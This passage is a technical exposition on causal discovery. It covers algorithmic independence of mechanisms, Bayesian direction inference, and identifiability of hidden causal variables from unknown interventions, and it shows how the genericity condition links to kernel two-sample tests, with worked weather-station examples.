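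For a normal cause distribution, the same subtraction gives nothing. In the linear example with normal altitudes, the mechanism T := 15 − 6A + N_T has a noise variance of 16, and the equation becomes

ξ″ = 2.25 + 0.375/g′.

With the reversed slope g′ = −0.06, this gives ξ″ = −4, which corresponds to the correct standard deviation of 0.5 km. But without g′ the mechanism does not determine the spread of altitudes. We have to supply one number to get the variance and another to get the mean, and a normal distribution has no other parameters. The bound is zero, and the earlier parameter count showed that the two parts share nothing. The principle therefore gives no reason to dismiss this exception, even though it is the best known one.

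The waiting-time example lies in between. Its cause is a constant multiple of the logarithm of a gamma variable, so the cause distribution has three parameters. The mechanism fixes the multiple and leaves the other two free. In the original example, which uses plain logarithms and a slope of −1, the multiple is 1, which a short program can print. The cause distribution and the mechanism therefore share at most a constant amount of information, even though they must match exactly. More generally, two objects cannot share more information than the simpler one contains, so a system with a simple mechanism or a simple cause distribution can be exactly matched without violating algorithmic independence.

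Janzing and Steudel therefore consider the inference more reliable when the cause distribution is complex. The bound requires a lower limit on that complexity, but Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Any program that prints a description of the cause distribution gives an upper limit, but no calculation can supply a lower limit for an arbitrary distribution. Janzing and Steudel get around this by considering typical members of a family of distributions. In a family with d parameters, describing a typical member to precision ε takes about (d/2) log(1/ε) bits. "Typical" here refers to a random draw of the parameters, so the argument again relies on a probability distribution over systems, which they had set out to avoid.

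Real data raise two further problems. First, the observed frequencies can share information even if the true distributions do not. With continuous data, for example, each value of the cause usually occurs once, so the list of values for which we have an estimate of p(y | x) is also the complete list of observed values of the cause. Janzing and Steudel therefore propose grouping the values of the cause into bins and estimating the mechanism from a subsample in which every bin has the same number of observations. Second, the relation between binned variables also depends on how the cause is distributed within each bin, so the bins must be narrow.

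The other problem is that a finite sample can only show that an additive noise model fits approximately. Janzing and Steudel prove a version of the bound for this case, for variables with m possible values and arithmetic modulo a prime m, but it applies only if the dependence between the noise and the supposed cause is extremely weak. For m = 11 and a crude precision of ε = 1, the mutual information must be at most about 10⁻¹⁴, even if all 121 cells of the table are equally likely. Estimates of mutual information from n observations are accurate to about 1/n, so checking this condition would take roughly 10¹⁴ observations. The constants in the proof are probably far from the best possible, but as it stands the result applies in practice only in the limit of infinite data.

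### Which coincidences count

Lemeire and Janzing (2013), in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, apply the same reasoning to graphs with more variables. Faithfulness sometimes rejects a graph only because a single mechanism is simple. For example, suppose X determines Y exactly in the chain X → Y → Z. Then Y and Z are independent given X, although the graph does not imply this independence. Faithfulness therefore rejects the true graph, while algorithmic independence accepts it because no two mechanisms match each other.

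Faithfulness and algorithmic independence also differ on matches between mechanisms. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end, wired so that flipping either switch changes the light. If the second switch is up exactly half the time, the position of the first is independent of whether the light is on. This remains true if the wiring fails at random in, say, 10 per cent of cases. Faithfulness therefore rejects the graph in which both switches affect the light. Lemeire (2016), in *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, analyses this pattern and concludes that algorithmic independence does not reject the graph. The independence requires the frequency of the second switch to match the wiring, but that frequency is ½, which already has such a short description that knowing the wiring hardly shortens it.

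Lemeire restates the general rule from his paper with Janzing. Suppose one parameter is a function f of others, at least one of which belongs to a different mechanism. Algorithmic independence fails if describing f takes fewer bits than describing the parameter directly, given the rest of its own mechanism. In the exercise example, the two paths cancel if c = −ab, so f is "multiply and change the sign", which takes very few bits to describe. If a and b have 20 unrelated decimal digits each, and c matches −ab to 20 digits, using f saves around 66 bits and we should reject the graph. If a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = −0.3, it saves practically nothing, but faithfulness treats both cases alike.

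Lemeire and Janzing trace the disagreement to different priors. The usual justification of faithfulness assumes a prior with a density, whereas they justify algorithmic independence with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives an object with complexity K a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Simple values such as ½ then have positive probability, and so do coincidences among them. This seems closer to how people reason about wiring and dice, but it weakens step 3, because simple mechanisms will sometimes match even if each is drawn independently.

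For discrete variables, Lemeire also proves that algorithmic independence implies faithfulness if every parameter is complex given the rest of its mechanism, no arrow is redundant, no variable is an exact function of the others, and no mechanism has a certain proportional form. A mechanism has this form if, for example, one cause multiplies the probability of an outcome by 1.5 whatever the value of the other cause. Two independent causes then stay independent among the cases with that outcome, whereas selecting on a common effect normally makes its causes dependent.

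### Does a matched model have to be false?

The principle of independent causal mechanisms is a claim about the true model. If the true model always has independent parts, then a model with matched parts is false. But the principle does not imply that wrong models have matched parts, and for linear relations between normal variables they do not. Showing that a particular kind of wrong model would have matched parts requires a theorem such as Janzing and Steudel's.

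The word "always" is also too strong, since an engineer can match two machines, as in the rod-cutting example. Janzing and Steudel allow for this by interpreting shared information as a sign that either the causal hypothesis is wrong or the mechanism and the source of the cause did not arise independently, though we cannot determine which from the data.

So matched parts are evidence against a model, and the strength of that evidence depends on the alternatives. The universal prior makes this precise. Give each part of a model a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, independently of the other part, and consider the two directions equally likely beforehand. Both models produce the same joint distribution, so they differ only in the cost of describing their parts separately. Up to a constant factor, the odds in favour of X → Y are then 2 to the power of

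I(p(y) : p(x | y)) − I(p(x) : p(y | x)).

The shared information is thus a logarithm of odds. In the heater example, the reversed model described two numbers twice. If each number has 20 binary digits and the parts of the true model share no information, the odds against the reversed model are about a trillion to one. Janzing and Steudel's theorem gives a lower bound for only one of the two terms. The terms would cancel if an engineer had matched the parts of the true system just as closely.

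Practical methods replace K with the length of a description in some fixed code, and they also have to encode the data. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* shows that, given the true distribution, encoding the data takes the same number of bits on average in both directions, up to a constant. The inferred causal direction therefore depends on the lengths of the two model descriptions, which depend on the choice of code.

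### Independent priors on the cause and the mechanism

Bayesian methods make such a choice explicitly. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) express the principle as a condition on the prior. For the model X → Y, they place independent priors on the cause distribution and the mechanism, and for Y → X they do the same with the roles exchanged. They compute the probability of the observed dataset under each model, averaged over its priors, and choose the direction with the higher value.

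This can work even if both models can reproduce every distribution, so that maximum likelihood cannot separate them. Dhir and colleagues prove that the two models assign the same probability to every dataset only if the independence also holds in the reverse direction. That is, if we draw a random system from the X → Y model and compute p(y) and p(x | y), those two must also be independent across draws, and likewise for systems drawn from the Y → X model. Otherwise, some datasets are more probable under one model than the other. The method does not need step 1, and it can also count against contrived models like those from the Darmois construction.

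An example with two yes/no variables shows how much depends on the priors. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a rash and 30 per cent have a fever, and that the two are associated. Under "rash causes fever", three probabilities describe the system: that of a rash, that of a fever with a rash, and that of a fever without one. Let each have an independent uniform prior, and do the same for "fever causes rash". As the dataset grows, the ratio of the two averaged probabilities approaches

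(0.3 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 7/3

in favour of the rash as the cause. The strength of the association does not matter.

If the prior for the frequency p of the cause is instead proportional to p(1 − p), which favours middling frequencies, and the mechanism's prior stays uniform, the ratio becomes exactly 1, because independence also holds in the reverse direction. With a prior proportional to p²(1 − p)², the ratio is 3/7 and the fever becomes the more likely cause. All three priors treat the cause and the mechanism as independent, as the principle requires. The favoured direction therefore depends on the shape of the priors, which the principle does not specify.

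More data would not correct a bad choice. An infinite dataset tells us the joint distribution, and the remaining odds are the ratio of the probability densities that the two models assign to that distribution in advance. Identifiability in the strict sense is the special case in which one of these densities is zero. In general, as Dhir and colleagues show, the probability of choosing the wrong direction is

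½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of datasets under the two models. TV is 1 if no dataset can come from both and 0 if the models are equivalent.

For their own model, which passes random noise through flexible random functions, Dhir and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 points and estimated an error probability of about zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. This estimate holds if real systems resemble draws from the prior. If they do not, the true error probability differs from the calculated one by at most half the sum of two total variation distances, one for each causal direction, between the distributions of real and simulated datasets. Because these distances compare whole datasets, they approach 1 as the datasets grow if the real systems lie even slightly outside the model class, and the bound then permits any error rate.

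Benchmarks give more direct evidence. On real cause-effect pairs, the method scored 78.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 63.9 for an additive noise method and 76.6 for the best competitor. On synthetic data with additive noise, it scored 89.3, slightly below the additive noise method's 90.7. The flexible prior seems to improve scores considerably when the additive noise assumption is false, with little loss when it is true.

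Priors also matter in the linear case with normal variables. Dhir and colleagues point out that most independent priors on the slope and variances favour one direction, even though both directions can produce the same joint distributions. The preference depends on the sizes of the variances, so recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius could reverse it. They therefore rescale both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. The two directions are then equivalent if they have the same prior, so the method leaves the direction undecided.

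### Theorems that hold almost surely

Causal discovery models trained on large numbers of simulated systems are a recent form of the Bayesian approach. The simulator defines the prior, and with enough training the model's output approaches the posterior probability of each causal graph. In *DAG-FM*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a simulator that draws each mechanism from one of four families: linear with non-normal noise, nonlinear with additive noise, location-scale and post-nonlinear. Assuming faithfulness, no hidden common causes and some further identifiability conditions, they prove that the true graph has posterior probability 1 given the full observational distribution, a property they call almost sure identifiability.

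Qiao and colleagues also use the phrase "almost surely", but they apply it to the random sample of data. They assume that no wrong graph can mimic the right one, which excludes the exceptional systems from the start. A guarantee based on the posterior allows these systems as long as the prior gives them probability zero.

The simulator of Chen and colleagues includes linear functions and Gumbel noise, which has the distribution of minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time. If the cause and the noise are both Gumbel and the negative slope has exactly the right value, a nonlinear additive model also fits the system in reverse. A simulator that draws slopes from a continuous distribution will never hit that value. A simulator that set one slope in a hundred by taking the ratio of two waiting times, which is a common way to construct a variable, would produce this reversible case regularly.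 The posterior would then remain divided between the two directions however much data we had.

The guarantee also does not cover the simulator that Chen and colleagues use for training, because it includes a fifth family of unrestricted mechanisms, in which the noise is one more input to a random function. They acknowledge that this family has no identifiability theorem, but report that the model can still often find the graph because the random functions have regularities of their own. For these mechanisms, the graph the model infers depends on which functions the simulator tends to produce, just as the answer about rash and fever depended on the prior for p.

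## The genericity condition for hidden causal variables

The results for two variables assume that both the cause and the effect have been measured, but often they have not. A camera, for example, records pixels, while the things that influence one another are the objects in front of it. Causal representation learning is the problem of recovering such hidden variables, and the causal relations between them, from the data they produce.

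Suppose we have only two sensor readings from each weather station, and each reading depends on both altitude and temperature in an unknown way. If we had measured altitude and temperature directly, one intervention would settle the causal direction. If moving the stations uphill made them colder, we could conclude that altitude affects temperature. With only the sensor readings, we can see that moving the stations changes the readings, but we do not know which function of the readings is the altitude.

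In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one intervention on each of two hidden variables is enough to identify them if a genericity condition holds. They do not restrict the form of the mechanisms or of the mixing function that produces the readings.

### Three datasets and one mixing function

Let V1 be the hidden cause and V2 the hidden effect. The readings are X = f(V1, V2), with the same mixing function f in three environments:

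e0: p1(v1) p2(v2 | v1)

e1: p̃1(v1) p2(v2 | v1)

e2: p1(v1) p̃2(v2)

In the example, e0 contains ordinary stations. In e1 people have moved the stations, and in e2 heating systems set each station's temperature at random, regardless of its altitude. We know which dataset is e0, but the other two are unlabeled, so we do not know which came from the intervention on the cause.

A candidate solution consists of a function that turns the readings into two numbers Z1 and Z2, a graph, and a choice of which dataset belongs to which variable. If the graph has an arrow, we call the cause Z1. A candidate still counts as correct if it rescales each variable, even nonlinearly, or if it swaps the two variables when there is no arrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that no interventional data can remove these ambiguities, because every intervention on the original variables has an exact counterpart on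 the rescaled ones.

### The assumptions

The mixing function must be invertible, and both it and its inverse must be differentiable. Both interventions must be perfect and leave the other mechanism alone. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, which for two variables means only that V1 and V2 are dependent if there is an arrow between them. Candidates have to meet these requirements too. There are four further assumptions:

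- **A1.** All densities are positive everywhere and continuously differentiable.
- **A2.** We have the observational dataset e0, known as such, and one perfect intervention on each variable, with unknown targets.
- **A3.** The ratios p̃1(v1)/p1(v1) and p̃2(v2)/p2(v2 | v1) have nonzero derivatives, in v1 and v2 respectively, at every point.
- **A4.** Let R = p̃2(V2)/p2(V2 | V1). There is a continuous function φ for which the average of φ(R) in e0 differs from its average in e1.

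A1 is a technical convenience, but A2 is harder to weaken. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) gives a counterexample with two normally distributed variables and an intervention on each, but no observational data. Such cases are difficult because one linear change of variables can make any two covariance matrices diagonal, so two datasets of normal variables always fit a model in which the hidden variables do not affect each other.

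The intervention on the effect is also necessary. Without it, we could replace temperature with temperature plus any function of altitude and adjust the mechanism to match. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Component Analysis* that leaving out the intervention on a variable that has causes prevents identification even if we know the graph. An intervention that changes only the noise N_T and keeps the dependence on altitude is not enough either, because a model whose hidden variables are the two independent noises would then fit all three datasets.

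A3 ensures that each intervention makes a visible difference everywhere. Liang and colleagues describe what can go wrong without it. If the densities of all three datasets are flat and equal on some square, we can rotate the points in a disc inside that square, by an angle that falls to zero at the edge of the disc. This leaves the densities unchanged, but the new variables mix the old ones inside the disc. Liang and colleagues' version of A3 only has to hold almost everywhere, so it allows exceptions along a line.

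A4 is the genericity condition. The density ratio R is the factor by which heating makes a given combination of altitude and temperature more or less common. The theorem is about continuous variables, but yes/no variables illustrate the idea. Suppose that 80 per cent of low stations and 20 per cent of high ones are warm, and that heating makes 90 per cent of stations warm at any altitude. Suppose also that half the stations are low in e0 and 90 per cent are low in e1.

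| Station | R | Share in e0 | Share in e1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, warm | 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 | 40% | 72% |
| low, cold | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| high, warm | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 10% | 2% |
| high, cold | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 40% | 8% |

The average of R is 1 in both datasets, as it is in every system, so a linear φ always has the same average in both. However, values of 4.5 are five times as common in e0 as in e1, so a φ that is large near 4.5 and zero elsewhere has different averages. If no φ has different averages, then R has the same distribution in e0 and e1. A4 is therefore equivalent to R having different distributions in e0 and e1.

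### Candidates with the right targets

The true variables are an invertible function ψ of the candidate variables, with V1 = ψ1(Z1, Z2) and V2 = ψ2(Z1, Z2). Since both pairs describe the same readings, their densities differ at each point by a factor that measures how much ψ stretches space there. We do not know this factor, but it is the same in all three datasets, so it cancels when we divide one dataset's density by another's.

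Write q for the candidate's densities, and suppose first that the candidate assigns e1 to the cause and e2 to the effect. Dividing e1 by e0 removes the mechanism of the effect on both sides and leaves

q̃1(z1)/q1(z1) = p̃1(v1)/p1(v1).

The left side does not change with z2. By A3, the right side changes whenever v1 does. Hence v1 does not change with z2, and V1 is a function of Z1 alone.

For V2, we use e2, where the effect is independent of the cause in both descriptions. For each fixed value of z1, the function that takes z2 to v2 must turn the distribution q̃2 into p̃2. Only two monotonic functions do this, one increasing and one decreasing. Neither depends on z1, and a continuous ψ2 cannot switch between them as z1 changes, so V2 is a function of Z2 alone. This step needs a perfect intervention, since an imperfect one would leave v1 and z1 in the equation.

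The candidate thus has the right variables, possibly on different scales. Its graph is also right, because rescaling two variables separately does not change whether they are dependent.

### Candidates with swapped targets

A candidate can also get the targets the wrong way round, with e1 as the intervention on its effect Z2 and e2 as the intervention on its cause Z1. Dividing e2 and e1 by e0 now gives

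q̃1(z1)/q1(z1) = p̃2(v2)/p2(v2 | v1)

q̃2(z2)/q2(z2 | z1) = p̃1(v1)/p1(v1).

The earlier argument fails because the right side of the upper equation contains both hidden variables, and changes in one can offset changes in the other. These equations alone allow Z1 to be a complicated mixture of altitude and temperature.

But the right side of the upper equation is R, so R is a function of Z1 alone. In the candidate, e0 and e1 differ only by an intervention on Z2, which does not affect Z1. Z1 therefore has the same distribution in both datasets, and so does R. This contradicts A4, so no candidate with swapped targets can fit.

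In the table, the candidate would need a variable that determines R and is unaffected by moving the stations. No such variable exists, because moving the stations changes how often R equals 4.5.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument. For both e0 and e1, they calculate the density of R from the candidate and from the true model, then compare the results. Their calculation uses A3 to invert the density ratios, but the shorter argument does not need A3.

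All of this assumes an arrow from V1 to V2. Without one, R = p̃2(V2)/p2(V2) depends only on V2, which has the same distribution in e0 and e1. The two averages in A4 are then equal for every φ, so A4 fails and the theorem, read literally, does not apply. The proof still covers systems without an arrow, and it does so without using A4. In these systems the upper ratio contains only v2, so by the argument for right targets, V2 is a function of Z1 and V1 is a function of Z2. The candidate has only swapped the names of two unconnected variables, so it makes sense to read A4 as a condition on systems that have an arrow.

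For those systems, A4 is no stronger than it has to be, because if it fails while the other assumptions hold, we can build a spurious solution, leaving aside some questions of smoothness. We use the Darmois construction again, with R itself as the false cause Z1. Z2 is a station's rank by altitude among the stations in e1 with the same value of R, expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

In e1, Z2 is uniformly distributed whatever the value of Z1, just as it would be after a perfect intervention on Z2. Z1 has the same distribution in e0 and e1 because A4 fails. The density of each point in e2 is R times its density in e0. Since R is Z1, the distribution of Z1 changes but the distribution of Z2 given Z1 does not, as would happen after an intervention on Z1. The model with the wrong variable as the cause therefore fits all three datasets exactly.

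### How far independent mechanisms support A4

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue for A4 with a particular φ, the square. The difference between the two averages is then

∫ (p̃1(v1) − p1(v1)) · I(v1) dv1, with I(v1) = ∫ p̃2(v2)²/p2(v2 | v1) dv2.

By A3, p̃1 and p1 differ. The integral can still be zero, but only if the positive and negative parts of their difference cancel exactly after weighting by I, which depends on the other two densities. The authors expect this not to happen for randomly chosen mechanisms, in line with the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

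They argue for this expectation without proving it, but one can prove a version of it by holding p1, p2 and p̃2 fixed and varying p̃1. Under A3, the distribution of R among stations at a given altitude, together with p̃2, determines the distribution of temperature at that altitude. If there is an arrow, the distribution of R must therefore change with altitude, and so must the average of some φ(R). A4 fails only if this average is the same under p̃1 as under p1.

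Suppose the equality holds, and people then switch to some other rule for choosing the altitude of a small random share of stations. The equality fails unless the other rule happens to give the same value again. Exceptions are therefore rare in the same sense as for additive noise.

This perturbation, however, changes p̃1, which is not one of the system's own mechanisms. The principle covers only p1 and p2, which nature sets. A4 also involves p̃1 and p̃2, which an experimenter usually chooses. The paper acknowledges this difference, but the difference weakens the argument more than the wording suggests, because A4 can fail even if p1 and p2 are unrelated.

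Suppose a crop's yield depends only on how far the temperature is from some ideal value. If an experimenter moves the average temperature from one degree above the ideal to one degree below it, and keeps the temperature normally distributed with the same spread, the distribution of R does not change. The experimenter created this coincidence by choosing a symmetric design, so it does not require any matching in nature.

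This also gives the experimenter a way to defend A4 without relying on nature. If the experimenter draws the settings of both interventions from a continuous range, without looking at the system, an exact match is very unlikely. This defense is unavailable if the environments come from events nobody designed, such as a change of climate. We would then need an extended principle, under which the new mechanisms are independent of the old ones and of each other.

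### What the experiment tests

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested the theorem on simulated data. They generated 50 systems with V1 := U1 and V2 := αV1 + U2, where both noises are standard normal and the slope α lies between 2 and 10 or between −10 and −2. They left out smaller slopes to avoid nearly unfaithful systems. Each intervention replaced its target variable with normal noise of variance 1 and mean +2 or −2. A random three-layer neural network mixed the two variables into two readings, and each dataset had 200,000 points.

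They fitted four models to each system, one for each combination of the right or wrong graph with the right or swapped targets. Each model used a flexible invertible neural network for the mixing function and linear mechanisms with normal noise. They ran each model from three random starts and kept the run that fit the validation data best.

The model with the right graph and targets fitted held-out data best in most of the 50 systems. Its hidden variables also correlated almost perfectly with the true ones, unlike those of the other models. Likelihood therefore seems usable for choosing the graph and the targets, at least when there are only four combinations to try.

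These systems do not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The logarithm of R is

log R = (m2 − αv1) v2 + (α²v1² − m2²)/2,

and its derivative in v2 is m2 − αv1. This is zero wherever v1 = m2/α, so A3 fails along a whole line. The line is not in some remote corner, either. Since m2 is 2 in size and α at least 2, it always lies within one standard deviation of the average of V1.

The failure is harmless here. The argument for right targets uses A3 only for the cause, whose ratio p̃1/p1 is an exponential function of v1 and has no flat point. With swapped targets, a fit would require R to be a function of Z1 alone. The derivatives of such a function, if they were both zero at some point, would also be zero along the whole curve through that point on which Z1 is constant. But both derivatives of R are zero at exactly one point, v1 = m2/α and v2 = m2. So no model with swapped targets can fit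 any of the 50 systems, whether or not A4 holds.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about A4. The wrong models could not have fitted perfectly even in a fine-tuned system, and where they fitted better than the right one, the cause must be finite data or imperfect training. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) supports a similar conclusion. It proves that any number of hidden variables with linear mechanisms and normal noise are identifiable from observational data and one perfect intervention per variable, with unknown targets and without any genericity condition. A real test of A4 would need nonlinear mechanisms, flexible candidate models, and systems at various distances from a violation.

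### More than two variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that their theorem extends to any number n of hidden variables, given one perfect intervention on each and suitable genericity conditions. They see the main obstacle as combinatorial. Only one of the n! ways to assign n interventional datasets to n variables is correct, which leaves one wrong assignment for two variables but 119 for five. For more than two variables, they prove identifiability only by using pairs of datasets from two different interventions on the same variable.

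They did run one experiment with three variables and a single intervention on each, in which V1 affected V2 and V3, the mechanisms were nonlinear, and the spread of the noise depended on the cause. They fitted models with flexible mechanisms, fixing the causal order but trying all six assignments of the targets. In most of the 20 systems, the best fit came from the true assignment or from the one that exchanges V2 and V3, which is equally correct because the two play the same role in the graph. The gap between right and wrong assignments was smaller than in the experiment with two variables. This gives the conjecture some support, though 20 systems with the same graph are limited evidence.

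No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a survey for statisticians by Moran and Aragam (2026), still describes identification without parametric assumptions as requiring two perfect interventions per variable. The theorems that require only one intervention per variable all make some other assumption. Liang and colleagues assume that the graph and the targets are known, and leave open whether knowing the graph is enough if the targets are known only up to a reordering. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, derive a result for one imperfect intervention per variable, but assume we know which datasets share an unchanged part.

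The short argument about R may let us avoid checking the assignments one by one. We can order the candidate's variables so that causes come before their effects, and check them in that order. Suppose the first k − 1 match true variables apart from scale, and call this set of true variables S. Suppose also that the candidate pairs its k-th variable with the dataset that really came from an intervention on V_i.

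The density ratio between that dataset and e0 is

R_i = p̃_i(v_i)/p_i(v_i | causes of V_i),

and in the candidate it depends only on the first k variables. Given the first k − 1, the k-th has the same distribution in every dataset except the one in which the candidate intervenes on it. The distribution of R_i given the variables in S must therefore also be the same in e0 and in all the other datasets.

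If S lacks one of the causes of V_i, an intervention on that cause should normally change this distribution. A genericity condition can require that at least one of the other interventions changes it. The candidate can then fit only if S contains all the causes of V_i, and then the k-th variable is V_i on some scale, by the two steps for right targets. Repeating this for every k recovers all the variables, and the graph then follows from faithfulness.

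With two variables, the new condition is exactly A4. In general, it must hold for each variable V_i and each set S that excludes V_i and at least one cause of V_i, and that includes every cause of its own members. A chain of ten variables has 45 such conditions, compared with 3,628,799 wrong assignments. If the argument is sound, it proves the conjecture in this form, and the number of assignments is not the real difficulty. The remaining question is whether such conditions are plausible, and each of them again involves distributions that an experimenter chose.

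## Witness functions in kernel tests and in the genericity condition

A4 requires that some continuous function φ of the density ratio R have different averages in e0 and e1. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen and colleagues remark that we can think of φ as a "witness function of genericity", like the witness functions in kernel tests. They do not develop the comparison, but it leads to a way to check A4 on the sensor readings without first recovering altitude and temperature.

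### The largest gap in averages

A two-sample test uses samples from two sources to decide whether the sources have the same distribution. Comparing averages is not enough, because distributions with the same average can differ in spread, and those with the same average and spread can differ in shape. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) starts from the theorem that two distributions are equal exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. If the distributions differ, at least one such function therefore has a different average under each.

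With finite data, we cannot search through all continuous functions. If two samples have no value in common, some continuous function equals 1 on every point of the first sample and 0 on every point of the second. Its averages over the two samples differ by 1 even if both come from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues therefore use a kernel to limit the size and roughness of the functions they allow.

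A kernel k(x, t) measures how similar x and t are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − t)²/2σ²) is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Fixing x gives a bump centred on x, and weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, make up a space of functions. Each function in the space has a norm, which is larger for taller and rougher functions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of two distributions p and q is the largest gap between the average of f under p and its average under q, over all functions f with norm at most 1. The norm has to be bounded because multiplying f by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000.

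We can find the largest gap without a search. Averaging the bumps of all points drawn from p gives a function called the mean embedding,

μ_p(t) = average of k(x, t) over x drawn from p.

The average of any f in the space equals the inner product of f with μ_p. The gap is therefore the inner product of f with μ_p − μ_q, which is largest when f is a positive multiple of μ_p − μ_q. Hence

MMD = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖ and f*(t) = (μ_p(t) − μ_q(t)) / MMD.

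The function f* is the witness function. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

Some kernels do not detect every difference between distributions. The functions belonging to k(x, t) = xt are straight lines through the origin, so this kernel compares only means. The kernel (xt + 1)² compares only means and mean squares, so it gives an MMD of zero between the normal and Laplace distributions above. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The MMD is then zero only for equal distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

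### A4 as a comparison of two distributions

In the example with yes/no variables, R takes four values. For a variable with finitely many values, the simplest characteristic kernel is 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. The mean embedding is then the list of probabilities, and the MMD is the Euclidean distance between two such lists.

| R | Share in e0 | Share in e1 | Difference | Witness f* |
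|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 40% | 8% | +0.32 | +0.69 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| 1.125 | 40% | 72% | −0.32 | −0.69 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 2% | +0.08 | +0.17 |

The MMD is √(0.32² + 0.08² + 0.32² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.47. The witness averages 0 in e0 and −0.47 in e1, so it is one of the functions φ that A4 requires.

To see what other choices of φ do, we can first average φ(R) over the stations at one altitude:

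∫ p2(v2 | v1) φ(p̃2(v2)/p2(v2 | v1)) dv2.

If φ(y) = y, p2 cancels and leaves the integral of p̃2, which is 1 at every altitude. No linear φ can therefore establish A4.

If φ(y) = −log y, the integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base mechanism p2 at that altitude and the intervened mechanism p̃2. It measures how much the heating system changes temperatures there. In the example it is 0.04 for low stations and 1.36 for high ones, because low stations are mostly warm anyway. Half the stations in e0 are low, against 90 per cent in e1, so the divergence averages 0.70 in e0 and 0.18 in e1. This φ shows that A4 holds whenever heating changes temperatures more, on average, at the altitudes of one dataset than at those of the other. Squaring works similarly, since the average of R² − 1 at a given altitude is another common measure of the distance between p̃2 and p2.

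A single measure of this kind can fail to detect a difference. Suppose that 70 per cent of stations are warm with heating, and that without heating 90 per cent of low stations and about 46.8 per cent of high ones are warm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then 0.116 at both altitudes, so the average of −log R is the same in e0 and e1 wherever people put the stations. R itself takes the values 0.78 and 3 at low stations and 1.50 and 0.56 at high ones, so its distribution changes whenever the proportion of low stations changes. A4 therefore holds here, but comparing averages of −log R does not show it.

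A characteristic kernel avoids this problem. A4 holds exactly when R has different distributions in e0 and e1, and with such a kernel this is equivalent to a positive MMD between the two distributions. The witness function f* is then a φ that satisfies the condition. The squaring function that von Kügelgen and colleagues use as an example is the witness function of a weaker kernel, (xt + 1)². For this kernel, the difference between the mean embeddings has a term in t and a term in t². The term in t is proportional to the difference between the means of R in e0 and e1, which is zero, so the witness function is a multiple of t².

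### Dependence on the environment label

We can also state A4 as a dependence. If we pool the stations of e0 and e1 and give each station a label E for its dataset, then R has the same distribution in both datasets exactly when R and E are independent.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is used to test whether two variables are independent. It is the MMD between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions, which are equal if the variables are independent. The kernel for pairs is the product of a kernel for each variable. As Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) note in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, HSIC is a valid measure of dependence if both kernels are characteristic.

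For R and E, the two tests measure the same thing. Let w be the share of pooled stations that come from e0, and write P0 and P1 for the distributions of R in e0 and e1. The joint distribution minus the product is w(1 − w)(P0 − P1) for stations from e0, and the negative of that for stations from e1. If the kernel for labels is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, this gives

HSIC = √2 · w(1 − w) · MMD.

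With equal numbers of stations from both datasets, HSIC is about 0.16 in the example. Its witness is a function of both R and E, proportional to f*(R) for stations from e0 and to −f*(R) for stations from e1.

### A ratio we can observe

So far R has been a ratio of hidden quantities. But the densities of the readings x differ from those of the hidden variables only by a stretching factor, which cancels between environments as it did in the identifiability proof:

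R = (density of x in e2) / (density of x in e0)

S = (density of x in e1) / (density of x in e0) = p̃1(v1)/p1(v1).

We can therefore compute both ratios for every station without knowing its altitude or temperature. We can estimate R by labeling readings from e2 with 1 and readings from e0 with 0, then training a regression to predict the label. If the datasets are equally large and the fit is perfect, the prediction c(x) is the probability that x came from e2, and R = c/(1 − c). *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) uses the same kind of regression to learn a witness function.

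With an arrow from V1 to V2, S depends only on altitude. Heating the stations does not move them, so S has the same distribution in e0 and e2. In the example, S is 1.8 for low stations and 0.2 for high ones, and each group makes up half the stations in both datasets. By contrast, R has a different distribution in e1 than in e0 exactly when A4 holds.

This gives a way to find the targets without fitting any model of the hidden variables. The method computes the density ratio of each unlabelled dataset to e0, then checks whether the distribution of this ratio changes between e0 and the other unlabelled dataset. If A4 holds, the distribution changes only for the ratio from the intervention on the effect.

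If neither ratio changes, either there is no arrow or A4 fails. We can tell which by checking whether R and S are dependent in e0. Without an arrow, R is a function of V2 and S is a function of V1, so they are independent. With an arrow, S determines the altitude because of A3, and the distribution of R changes with altitude, so they are dependent. With unlimited data, we could therefore recognise an exceptional system, but we still would not know which dataset came from which intervention, because a model with swapped targets would fit equally well.

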